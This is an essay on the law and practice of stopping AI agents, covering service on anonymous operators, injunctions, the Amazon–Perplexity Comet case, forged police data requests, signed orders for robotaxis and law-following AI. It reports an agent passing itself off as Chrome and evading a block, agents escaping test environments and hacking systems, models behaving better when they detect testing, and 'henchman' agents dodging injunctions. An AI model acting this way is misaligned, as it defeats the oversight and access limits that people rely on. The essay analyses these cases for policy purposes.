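A London judge's order has no automatic force in California, so suppose the owner starts again in a federal court there. The owner first has to name a defendant. With only an email address, the owner can sue "John Doe" and ask the judge to allow a subpoena to the email provider before the parties would normally exchange evidence. The provider may take weeks to answer, and the name it holds may be false.

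The owner then has to serve the papers. Under Rule 4 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, someone can hand the summons and complaint to the defendant, leave them at the defendant's home with another resident of suitable age, or deliver them to a person the defendant has authorised to accept them. If none of that is possible, a judge can often approve another method. That method must provide notice "reasonably calculated" to reach the people concerned, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* in 1950. In *Rio Properties v. Rio International Interlink* in 2002, a federal appeals court approved service by email under that standard because the defendant, a foreign betting business, preferred email and the claimant had failed to reach it any other way.

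A judge can issue a temporary restraining order under Rule 65(b) before the defendant has received notice if waiting would cause serious harm. The claimant must provide sworn facts that show the harm, and the claimant's lawyer must explain any attempt to give notice. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. A preliminary injunction, which usually lasts until trial, requires notice to the other side. For either order, the claimant normally has to pledge money in case the order proves wrong.

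The order commands a person, and nobody from the court switches the agent off. If that person disobeys, the claimant has to return and ask the judge to hold them in contempt, so it helps to find out early who can stop the agent.

### Whom an injunction binds

Under Rule 65(d), an injunction binds only people who have actual notice of it and who are:

- parties to the case;
- the parties' officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys; or
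- others "in active concert or participation" with any of them.

AI agents are not agents in the legal sense, which means people or companies with legal authority to act for someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A judge therefore can't hold an AI agent in contempt, and its user can't escape an injunction by leaving the forbidden act to the software.

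The same distinction decides whether an emailed order counts as notice. The law generally treats an employer as knowing about a court paper that an employee receives in the course of their job. Software has no such role, so if only the agent has read an emailed order, the user does not yet have actual notice.

Commercial law is more relaxed about notice than contempt law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a person can receive an electronic message without knowing that it has arrived. That rule is reasonable for an invoice but harder to justify for a court order, because violating an order can lead to prison for contempt. Courts would have less sympathy for a user who set up an agent to avoid seeing court papers, since they often treat deliberate blindness as knowledge. Honest users could avoid most of the problem if their agents forwarded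 anything resembling a court paper to their phones without acting on it.

### A chat box, a token and a mixer

Courts had to decide how to reach missing defendants in cryptocurrency cases before AI agents made the question common. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO over an unregistered trading platform. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, has no central governing body, and people who hold its tokens vote on what it does. Ooki DAO had no one assigned to accept legal papers.

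In *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service*, Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the CFTC deliver the summons and complaint through the help chat box on the DAO's website, while posting a notice in its online forum. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, objected that the CFTC had not shown that either method would reach the token holders who had voted. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on DAO* (2022) reports that when the fund and three other groups asked the judge to reconsider, the CFTC mentioned at the hearing that it knew of token holders living and doing business in the United States. Judge Orrick had not known this, and he told the CFTC to serve two of them as well.

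On 20 December the judge upheld the service, as Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) reports. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) explains that he treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, like a club. California law lets a judge direct how to deliver papers to such an association when it has appointed nobody to receive them. No one appeared to defend Ooki DAO, and in June 2023 the court imposed a default penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website shut. The order also applied to the companies providing the site's hosting and domain name.

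The forum notice suits AI agents better than the chat box, because an AI system may well answer an agent company's chat box now, leaving the claimant still without a human to serve. The association theory also needs several people with a common purpose, whereas many self-hosted agents have one owner who is hiding. The most useful part of the case is probably the judge's later view that a claimant who knows of a human to serve should serve that human too.

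In *LCX v. Doe*, also from 2022, thieves stole about $8 million from LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange in Liechtenstein, and investigators traced about $1.3 million to a digital wallet whose owner was unknown. A New York judge let LCX's lawyers send the wallet a token containing a link to the court papers. State law allows a judge to devise a method of service when the ordinary ones are impracticable, and the wallet was the one place where the thieves were known to be active. The lawyers could also see whether anyone clicked the link. An English judge approved similar service that summer in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*.

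This method can work for agents because an anonymous owner still has to give the agent instructions or collect its earnings somewhere, and a message left there has a fair chance of reaching them. The owner of the agent that attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh, for instance, was using its GitHub account. But a click on the link is weaker evidence that a person saw the message than it was in 2022, because an agent that manages a wallet may open the link itself. The court secured the money separately, by ordering the consortium behind the cryptocurrency to freeze the wallet, which would have worked even if the thieves had never read the message.

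*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* concerned software that no one controlled. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", which pools people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't match deposits to withdrawals. The Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022 because North Korean hackers were using it. Its developers had already given up the ability to change the central programs. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that these programs were not "property" that the Treasury could block, because nobody owned them or could exclude anyone from using them. The programs had kept running throughout the sanctions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

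Few AI agents are like this, because an agent needs a computer, electricity and a model, and somebody pays for them. An open-weight model is a closer match, because anyone can download it and the developer can't recall the copies. An order against the developer would not affect an agent already running on a copy, but an order against whoever runs that copy still could. The case would matter much more for an agent that held its own cryptocurrency and used it to rent computing power through programs that nobody could alter.

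### Amazon and the Comet shopping agent

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company with an office in San Francisco, over Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for the user. Perplexity was easy to name and serve, and Amazon had a specific demand and ample money for lawyers. Even so, Amazon had no binding order almost eleven months after its formal letter.

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public pages of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's Comet presented itself as Google Chrome and entered customers' accounts. According to a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Perplexity had been placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own in November 2024, and it agreed to stop. The letter also says that in early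 August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's assistant in its store and asked that it identify itself, and that Perplexity refused.

Amazon then put up a technical barrier to Comet on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. In a letter on Friday 31 October, Kaba demanded that Comet identify itself and gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on Monday to agree.

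Before Amazon sued, Perplexity had rejected its claims and accused it of using its market power to stifle competition, as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) reports. Perplexity's fear that Amazon would block its agent explains why a demand that the agent identify itself led to a lawsuit, though it doesn't justify passing the agent off as Chrome.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. In her view, the customers' permission was not enough once Amazon had refused permission itself. The order, as described in PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026), covered Perplexity, its employees and anyone acting in concert with it. It defined "AI agents" as Comet software that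 could act "autonomously or semi-autonomously" on other companies' websites, and required Perplexity to keep that software out of Amazon's protected systems. Perplexity also had to destroy the customer data it had obtained, including copies held by its web hosts and domain registrars. The judge refused Perplexity's request that Amazon pledge $1 billion as security.

The order is a good model for orders concerning agents because it describes the software precisely and commands the company. But Judge Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the appeals court paused it just before it would have taken effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the injunction never came into force.

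### Why the appeals court disagreed

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the central finding that Comet's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore decided that the person who had accessed Amazon's computers was the user.

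Comet's design was crucial to that conclusion. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the browser runs on the customer's own machine and requests Amazon's pages as any browser would. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, those servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could criminalise ordinary people who let an assistant shop for them. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

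Treating the user as the only one accessing the site is somewhat odd, because Perplexity's servers direct the assistant around it. The user is also the least practical person to pursue for anyone who wants to stop an agent. The court expressly left Amazon free to enforce its terms against each customer, but Amazon would be suing its own shoppers one at a time, whereas Perplexity could change the behaviour of every copy of Comet with an update. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carries McCarthy's article, asks where the ruling leaves those users and sees no easy answer.

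The court limited its decision to this statute and these facts, and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises that a court might rule differently on an agent whose own servers contact a website directly. An agent that works while its user's laptop is closed has to run somewhere else, often on its operator's servers, so the ruling may not cover many of the agents that people most want to stop.

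On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court left its decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by the activity of Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, the factual basis of the August ruling would be in doubt.

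| Date | Event | Days since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Amazon's formal demand | 0 |
| 4 November 2025 | Lawsuit and request for an injunction | 4 |
| 9 March 2026 | Injunction granted, but on hold | 129 |
| 17 March 2026 | On hold until the appeal ends | 137 |
| 4 August 2026 | Injunction overturned | 277 |
| 21 September 2026 | Amended complaint | 325 |

129 days passed between the demand and an order, and after 325 days there was still no binding requirement to stop. Counting from Amazon's first request that Comet identify itself would add about twelve weeks. This was a commercial dispute over a new legal question, and a judge would probably have moved much faster against an agent that was emptying bank accounts. But few people harmed by an agent will have Amazon's resources.

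Amazon was much quicker when it acted without going to court. On Sunday 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. But a technical block can fail just as quickly, as Amazon found in August 2025.

### Others who can cut an agent off

When nobody can find the operator, a claimant can turn to the companies the agent depends on. The times below are estimates of how long each company would need once it had decided to act.

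| Company | What it can cut off | How fast | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's answers to one customer's account | Minutes | Every other agent and product on that account |
| Cloud host | The rented computer on which the agent runs | Minutes | Anything else the customer runs there |
| Platform, such as a shop or email service | The agent's account on that platform | Minutes to hours | The user's own shopping or email |
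| Payment company | New purchases and payouts | Minutes; longer to recover money already sent | The user's ordinary spending |

An agent can't decide anything without a model, so an order to the model provider can stop it, at least until it switches models, as the one that attacked Shambaugh did. But if an agent company serves thousands of customers through one account, the provider can only cut off all of them unless the company tells it which customer is behind each request. The cloud host can stop the agent whatever model it uses, but it should copy the machine's disk first, because deleting the machine may destroy the logs. A payment freeze doesn't stop abusive messages, but it may be the hardest measure to evade, because opening a new payment account usually requires proof of identity.

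It is less clear when a judge can order these companies to act. An injunction against the operator binds them only if they know about it and then act in "active concert" with the operator. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family won an injunction against people who had defamed them, then asked a federal appeals court to enforce it against the website that carried the posts. The court refused because the website had done nothing since the order. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's highest court similarly declined to make Yelp remove a review, in a case where Yelp was not a party. The court relied partly on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

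A model provider is in a weaker position than Yelp, which only left a review in place, because the provider computes a new answer each time the agent takes a step. Continuing to supply those answers to a customer whom a court has ordered to stop looks much more like participation in the violation. It is also doubtful that Section 230 protects text written by a company's own model. No court seems to have settled either point, so a careful claimant would name the provider as a party or ask for an order addressed to it.

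The government can also use the All Writs Act to get a company's help. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on the Act to uphold an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two lines. A judge can order this kind of help if the company is closely enough connected to the matter and the burden is reasonable. Suspending one account is a light burden, but building a new system to find an agent among millions of users might not be.

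Brand owners already have a quick way to act against anonymous online sellers, which they use mostly in the federal court in Chicago. They list dozens or hundreds of shops in a sealed "Schedule A", get a restraining order before the sellers know about the case, and serve them by email. The order requires marketplaces and payment companies to freeze the sellers' accounts. This method would work well against the handbag agent and could take effect within days. Goldman criticised the practice in a 2023 essay for the *Columbia Law Review Forum*, arguing that judges approve long lists with little scrutiny and that innocent sellers settle because they can't reach their money. Agents would make orders against innocent sellers more likely, because a judge who hears from only one side can't easily tell whether an agent is selling counterfeits or second-hand originals.

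### The same agent in two places

Suppose the handbag agent runs on an agent company's servers and uses a model the company rents. The brand's owner reports the emails to the company at nine in the morning, with full copies and their arrival times. A conscientious company could trace the customer and suspend the agent by noon, without any order.

If the company refuses, the owner's lawyers might prepare an application that day and get a restraining order on the second or third day. Because the company is a registered business, it has an official addressee for legal papers, and delivery takes about an hour. Stopping the agent then takes minutes. The judge can also order the company to forward the papers to its customer. The company may not know the customer's real identity, but it has their billing email address, and the customer gets actual notice by opening an email sent there. Without that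 notice, the customer could take the same instructions to a competing service that evening and truthfully say they knew of no order.

If the user runs the agent at home on an open-weight model, no model provider or cloud host can cut it off. The email service can close the account within hours, but the agent may be able to open another. A marketplace can remove the listings, but the agent may be able to post new ones. The payment company can freeze the proceeds, which probably removes the reason for selling handbags but would not deter someone whose aim was harassment.

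The home internet provider could disconnect the agent, but that would also cut off everyone else in the house and might interrupt a child's homework or a relative's medical alarm. It would be better to have the provider identify the subscriber. If a subpoena takes two weeks and a process server needs a few days to find the person at home, the order arrives almost three weeks after the first email. The user can then stop the agent in a second by closing a program. If the user refuses, the owner has to start contempt proceedings while the agent keeps running. If the user is willing but away on holiday, stopping it may still take some time.

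### One hour in Europe

European law can move faster than American procedure, but its fastest power applies only to terrorist content. Under Regulation 2021/784, an authority in any member state can order a hosting service to remove such content, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order. To make this deadline workable, hosting services must maintain a contact point that can receive orders electronically, and the authority uses a standard form that gives the exact web address and the reasons for the order. Except in urgent cases, the authority must also explain the procedure to a service at least 12 hours before sending it a first order.

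A service can pause the deadline if the order contains an obvious error or if compliance is impossible for reasons outside its control. If the order comes from another country, the authority in the service's own country has 72 hours to review it on its own initiative. Fines for systematic failures can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. The system is well designed for taking down posts, including those an agent has published on a public site, but it would not stop the agent from publishing the same thing elsewhere, and it doesn't cover private emails.

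The Digital Services Act covers illegal content of any kind. It sets no one-hour limit, but a service that receives an order must tell the authority "without undue delay" what it has done. The power to issue the order comes from national or other EU law. Every online intermediary must have a contact point for authorities, and one based outside the EU must appoint a legal representative in a member state, who can be liable if the service disobeys. These requirements largely solve the problem of serving orders on a foreign platform, much as designated addressees do for e-Evidence orders seeking records. But the Act applies to services that carry, store or find other people's information, which clearly includes an email host but may not include a company whose agent buys things.

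The AI Act targets model developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, require changes, restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are strong powers against a model with a serious fault, but they are too slow and broad for one misbehaving agent. The Commission has to gather evidence and hear from the company, which is more likely to take months than hours. Withdrawing a model would also stop the work of everyone else who uses it.

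### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The company running the test can stop such an agent fastest, by shutting it down as soon as its staff notice. The owner of the system under attack can also disconnect that system if they know about the attack. No American authority seems to have a standing power to order an AI company to halt an agent within hours, comparable to the power California's section 38751 gives an officer beside a robotaxi.

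A federal prosecutor or a victim could ask a judge for a restraining order, and might get one the same day in an emergency. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning points to a person behind the tool, presumably the company that started the test. But the hacking law requires *intentional* access, and a company that built an enclosure to keep the agent in can say it intended the opposite. A judge might find it easier to act on a claim for trespass or negligence. By the time a judge issued an order, the agent might have finished, or copied stolen passwords somewhere the order did not mention.

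The Commission could not have stopped these agents in time either. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission had reportedly asked them by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported that month. If they are right, the Commission can act against a model once it is on the market but not while its developer is testing it, when an escape may show that the safeguards are inadequate.

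Authorities can't respond to an incident until they hear about it, and reporting deadlines vary widely. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

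California's definition of an incident may leave a bigger gap than its reporting deadline does. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's server and hurt nobody might not qualify. Even after a prompt report, officials in either state would still have to go to court or persuade the company to stop the agent.

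## Checking that an order is genuine, and whether an agent should obey it directly

A company that can stop an agent or hand over a customer's records within minutes has to decide just as quickly whether the person asking is really an official. Criminals have exploited this time pressure for years by forging police requests for emergency disclosure, often called emergency data requests.

### Forged requests from real police accounts

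In *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (4 November 2024), the FBI warned companies that criminals were probably breaking into American and foreign government email accounts and using them to send false emergency requests. One criminal was selling government email accounts along with stolen subpoenas that a buyer could use to pose as a police officer. Another charged $100 to teach people to write their own requests.

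Krebs on Security (2024), a news site that covers cybercrime, found a seller who charged $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request and offered a full refund if the company refused. The trade has continued, and *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access* (Miller-Osborn, 2026) describes a seller offering American police email accounts for $1,000 each. The United States has about 18,000 police jurisdictions whose accounts could be stolen, and Krebs on Security (2022) pointed out that a hacker needs only one mailbox in one of them.

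In September 2026 the British financial company Revolut confirmed that it had given customers' data to fraudsters who wrote from a genuine government email domain. The data included passport copies, verification selfies, bank statements and transaction histories (Martin, 2026, *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*). The fraudsters seem to have targeted wealthy people, many of them in the cryptocurrency business. Revolut blocked the address when it discovered the fraud, but could not get the passport copies back.

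Checking the sender's domain could not have exposed that fraud, but it would have stopped a cruder one. 404 Media reports that Verizon gave an alleged stalker his victim's address and phone logs even though he wrote from ProtonMail, an email service anyone can use. He later drove with a knife to where he believed the victim lived.

### Checking before the emergency

An emailed emergency request from a detective who believes someone will die tonight can look identical to one from a thief making the same claim. Spending an hour checking it may delay a rescue, but answering at once may help a stalker. Companies mostly answer. Krebs on Security reports that Verizon received more than 127,000 police demands in the second half of 2023, including more than 36,000 emergency requests, and provided records in about 90% of cases.

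The simplest check is to call back. The FBI advises companies that doubt a request to contact both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent. Contacting the authority is more important, because a thief who controls an officer's mailbox can use it to confirm the request. The company should also look up the telephone number itself instead of using the one in the email. A small police department may have nobody at its front desk at night, but its dispatchers should be able to confirm whether the officer exists and is working on the case.

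A careful reader can catch some forgeries without calling anyone. The FBI suggests looking for doctored signatures and logos, and for legal references that don't fit the sender, such as American statutes in a request from a foreign police force. PayPal refused a forged international request about a supposed child-trafficking investigation, even though the request included a case number and a legal code. Generative AI will presumably help forgers make fewer detectable mistakes.

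Companies can also check officials before an emergency by making them register. In 2024, 60 technology companies were receiving all their police requests through a portal run by Kodex, a firm founded by the former FBI agent Matt Donahue. Kodex rates each official by their history of valid requests and warns its other customers when one receives a fake. Over 12 months it handled 1,597 emergency requests, of which 485 (about 30%) failed a second check. The share of forgeries may be lower, because a genuine officer can also fail a check, and Kodex has an interest in making the problem look large. A rating based on past requests also disadvantages a small-town officer sending their first emergency request, which may be the only one they ever send.

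When companies require agencies to register before sending requests, criminals try to get accounts. The seller whom Miller-Osborn describes also offered access to Kodex for $2,000, although Donahue says that having an account does not guarantee being able to send a request. *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* (Paganini, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Google found that criminals had created an account in its own portal, which is supposed to serve only verified agencies. Google disabled the account and said that nobody had used it to request or see any data (SC Media's *Fraudulent Google law enforcement portal account deactivated*). Google fared better than Revolut, but the case suggests that companies should check new accounts at least as carefully as individual requests.

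How much checking an order needs should depend on whether the company can undo a mistake. A robotaxi company that obeys a false road closure can send its cars back a few minutes later, so it makes sense to obey first and call the dispatcher afterwards. A company cannot take back a home address once it has revealed it, so it should check first even when the request is urgent. Donahue warns that fraudsters may use orders to freeze an account, which look easy to undo, to build trust. Someone who has persuaded a bank to freeze an account may return weeks later as a familiar contact and ask the bank to transfer the money. The bank should therefore check the second request as if it had never heard from the sender.

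### What a signed order would contain

California's two-minute limit for geofencing messages leaves little time to call back. A digitally signed order would let a company's software do most of the checking in under a second.

Suppose a gas main breaks in an invented Californian city, and the fire department wants driverless cars to stay away from one block of Elm Street for two hours. An order that software could read and check might look like this:

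| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number and version | Order 318, version 1 | Stops anyone from reusing an old order, and shows which version is newest |
| Issuer | The city's fire dispatch centre, with the dispatcher's name | Gives the company someone to ring |
| Legal authority | Vehicle Code section 38751 | Shows which power the dispatcher is using |
| Target | The driverless cars of three named companies | Shows who has to act |
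| Action | Leave the area and stay out | Avoids an ambiguous "stop" |
| Place | The coordinates of four corners, and a street address | Lets software compare the two |
| Start and expiry | 14:00 to 16:00 | Ends the closure if nobody remembers to |
| Receipt | Reply within two minutes, listing any cars still inside | Tells the dispatcher who has not received the order |
| Appeal | A telephone number for mistakes, and the court for legal objections | Lets the company dispute the order |
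| Signature | A code made with the dispatch centre's private key | Shows who sent the order and that nobody has altered it |

The company would need the dispatch centre's public key beforehand, perhaps from a state register. When an order arrived, the company's software would check the signature, then check that the register lists this centre as authorised to close streets in this city. Because of the second check, someone who stole the key could only keep robotaxis off streets in one city, and only until the register withdrew the key. By comparison, someone who buys a police mailbox for $1,000 can write to any company in the world.

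Police departments would still lose keys. Donahue complains that many neglect basic account security, and a department that loses its passwords will probably lose its keys too. The state could issue keys on hardware devices that stay in the dispatch centre, and could require a second dispatcher to approve any closure larger than, say, one square mile.

Parts of this system already exist. The Common Alerting Protocol, an international format for public warnings, has fields for the sender, area, start time and expiry time, and a standard code for "avoid". A sender can update or cancel an earlier alert, and a recipient can acknowledge one. In the United States, officials who send alerts through the federal warning system must sign them digitally. Because the format is designed for warning people, it has no dedicated field for the legal power behind a command, but adding one would be easy.

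Road authorities have worked more on planned restrictions than on emergency ones. The Mobility Data Specification, which Los Angeles created in 2018 to manage rental scooters, lets a city publish no-parking zones and similar rules for operators' software to read. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require local authorities to supply details of their traffic orders as data. Either approach would suit a parade better than a gas leak, where a dispatcher has to send the order and get replies within minutes.

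### Closing one street to three fleets

The dispatcher sends the order to the three companies, A, B and C, at 14:00, and software at A and B acknowledges it within seconds. By 14:02 C has not replied, so the dispatcher's screen shows a warning. The dispatcher rings C's emergency line, and an employee there enters the closure by hand. Without receipts, the dispatcher might not learn that C had missed the order until one of its cars drove up to the leak.

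At 14:04 B reports that the dispatcher drew the boundary one block too wide, so it includes the entrance to a hospital that two of B's passengers are trying to reach. The signature is valid, but it only proves who sent the order. B is right to report the mistake but should obey the order for now, because a company that redraws boundaries it disagrees with could also redraw a correct one. At 14:07 the dispatcher sends version 2 with a smaller area. If a network delay brings version 1 to A's computers again at 14:10, they ignore it because its version number is lower.

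Software can catch some mistakes before they reach anyone, such as a street address that lies outside the closure's four corners, or a San Francisco longitude missing its minus sign, which puts the closure in the Yellow Sea. A boundary that is slightly too small is more dangerous and harder to catch, because it looks reasonable to everyone except the crew, who can smell gas outside it. The dispatcher should therefore send the map to the crew's tablets and the companies at the same time.

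The crew seals the leak by 15:10, and the dispatcher revokes the order. A and B return to Elm Street, but C misses this message too and keeps its cars away until the order expires at 16:00. C loses a few fares, but the delay endangers nobody. A forged revocation could send cars into the gas, so the companies should require a valid signature on a revocation, even if they would obey an unsigned closure while checking it.

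If the closure is still in force at 15:40, the dispatcher's software should prompt the dispatcher to decide whether to extend it, which leaves 20 minutes to ring any company that does not acknowledge the extension.

### Sirens, uniforms and traffic cones

Driverless cars already respond to orders that carry no digital signature, such as a siren to give way or an officer's raised hand to stop. In 2019, Waymo released a video of one of its cars following a police officer's hand signals at a junction in Arizona where the traffic lights had failed.

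Driverless cars don't always respond well to emergency vehicles. In August 2023 a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. Cruise said the car recognised the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise, but the engine was in the oncoming lane to get round a red light, and the car could not brake in time. Recognising the siren was evidently easier than predicting where the fire engine would go. The Waymo that tried to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 three years later suggests that the problem remains.

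A failure rate is hard to calculate from these incidents because people film robotaxis that block ambulances but rarely film the hundreds that pull over. A city could measure the rate by driving a fire engine with its siren on past robotaxis at different junctions, and by having officers direct the cars by hand in daylight, in rain and at night. The results would be more informative than a manufacturer's certificate that its cars can respond correctly.

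A self-driving car can't easily distinguish a police officer waving at it from a construction worker or a prankster in a yellow vest. In July 2023 protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, but each protester had to walk up to a car and could stop only one at a time. Someone on another continent could move a company's whole fleet by sending the company a forged message, so these messages need a signature even though hand signals don't.

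### The argument for law-following agents

An online agent sees no uniforms or flashing lights. Some researchers think it should nevertheless know the law and obey it without waiting for an order. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, make the most detailed case, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents can do things at a computer that would be illegal if a person did them.
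2. Penalties after the fact will often fail to deter this, especially when the agent works for a government.
3. Developers can design agents to refuse illegal acts, even when their users demand them.
4. The law should therefore require this design, at least where the stakes are high.

O'Keefe and his co-authors do not want agents to obey every law perfectly, and they care much more about agents obeying laws against murder than laws against jaywalking. They are confident that agents exercising government power should follow the law, but unsure about most other agents.

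**Agents can act illegally.** Some have escaped their test environments and hacked other companies' systems. It is harder to establish that an agent has committed an offence in law, because many offences require intent, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) says "cannot be straightforwardly applied" to AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways around this, including a criminal code for agents that leaves out some mental states or replaces them with outward signs. That might work for theft, where it is fairly clear what the agent did.

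A more serious gap is that an agent can cause harm without breaking any law. Legislators wrote most laws with human speed and numbers in mind, and *Legal Alignment* warns that large numbers of agents could learn to get round rules against manipulating financial markets.

**Penalties may not deter an agent.** O'Keefe and his co-authors use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever it expects the user to get away with it. Prison doesn't deter it, so it obeys only to keep its user out of trouble. They add that an injunction against the user doesn't change this, because a henchman would look for ways to disobey without exposing the user to contempt.

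In their best example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue the warden for violating the prisoner's constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner gets nothing, because the agent is not a "person" who can be sued, the state is immune, and the medical staff were deceived. A court might blame the official who put the agent in charge, but the prisoner would probably have to prove that the official knew the agent was likely to withhold medicine.

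The argument is weaker for private companies. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants thought making companies liable for their agents, much as employers are for their staff, would be enough of an incentive. Others doubted it because insurers will pay many of the claims, and insurance against hacking does not seem to have made companies much more secure. Few disputed that liability would restrain a government's agents less than it restrains its human officials.

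**Developers can build agents that refuse unlawful instructions.** O'Keefe and his co-authors compare agents with companies, which the law also shapes in advance. States charter companies only for lawful purposes, directors must not knowingly make a company break the law, and courts can dissolve a company that keeps doing so. Human agents also have no duty to obey unlawful instructions.

Older proposals required programmers to translate each law into code, but current models can read statutes and judgments directly. According to the workshop report, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on a standard test of legal reasoning, and models have improved since.

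An agent that knows the law may still not obey it, which Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls the main weakness of the proposal. Experiments have shown that capable models can recognise a test and behave better during it, so an agent might be certified as lawful and then break the law when nobody is watching. Hernandez Delgado recommends testing for this difference and monitoring agents after release. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that agents will not follow the law by default.

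This seems the weakest step in the argument, but it isn't a reason to abandon the project. An agent that refuses most illegal requests is better than one that refuses none, as long as nobody removes the other safeguards because the agent is certified. In a prison, a doctor should still be able to restore the medicine without the agent's permission.

### Unclear laws and unlawful orders

An agent that tries to follow the law will sometimes misread it. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that the agent could predict how a court would rule, much as federal judges do when a state's highest court has not settled a question of state law. It would have to leave out predictions such as "the judge will take a bribe". Predicting rulings would help with contracts and trademarks, but courts never consider many of the rules that bind governments, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on.

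The agent also needs to know whether to follow the wording of a law or its purpose. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent that follows only the wording will find loopholes, while one that follows the purpose has to make the moral judgements that a rule-based approach was supposed to avoid. Human judges face the same difficulty, but the parties can appeal a judge's decision, and a judge decides far fewer cases than an agent can.

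An agent that refuses too much also causes problems. Workshop participants observed that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that automatic compliance could lead to strict enforcement of rules where legislators never expected it. An agent might also learn that men commit more violent crime and start refusing men's requests more often, which could itself break discrimination law.

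Laws also conflict between countries. A genuine handbag first sold in the United States may be legal to resell there, but offering it for sale in Britain can infringe the brand's trademark. An agent that obeyed every country's law would apply the strictest rules everywhere, including some governments' bans on criticism of themselves. A more sensible agent would follow the law where its user lives and, for a particular sale, the law where the buyer lives, though this rule would still lead to disputes.

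An order can be genuine and still be unlawful. For example, a dispatcher with a valid key might close a street to keep robotaxis' cameras away from a protest. People can generally defy an order that an official had no power to give, though they risk being wrong about that. The rule for court orders is stricter. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights marchers who had defied an injunction without first asking a court to lift it, even though the law behind the injunction was constitutionally doubtful. An agent that ignored every injunction it considered invalid could get its user jailed even if it was right about the law.

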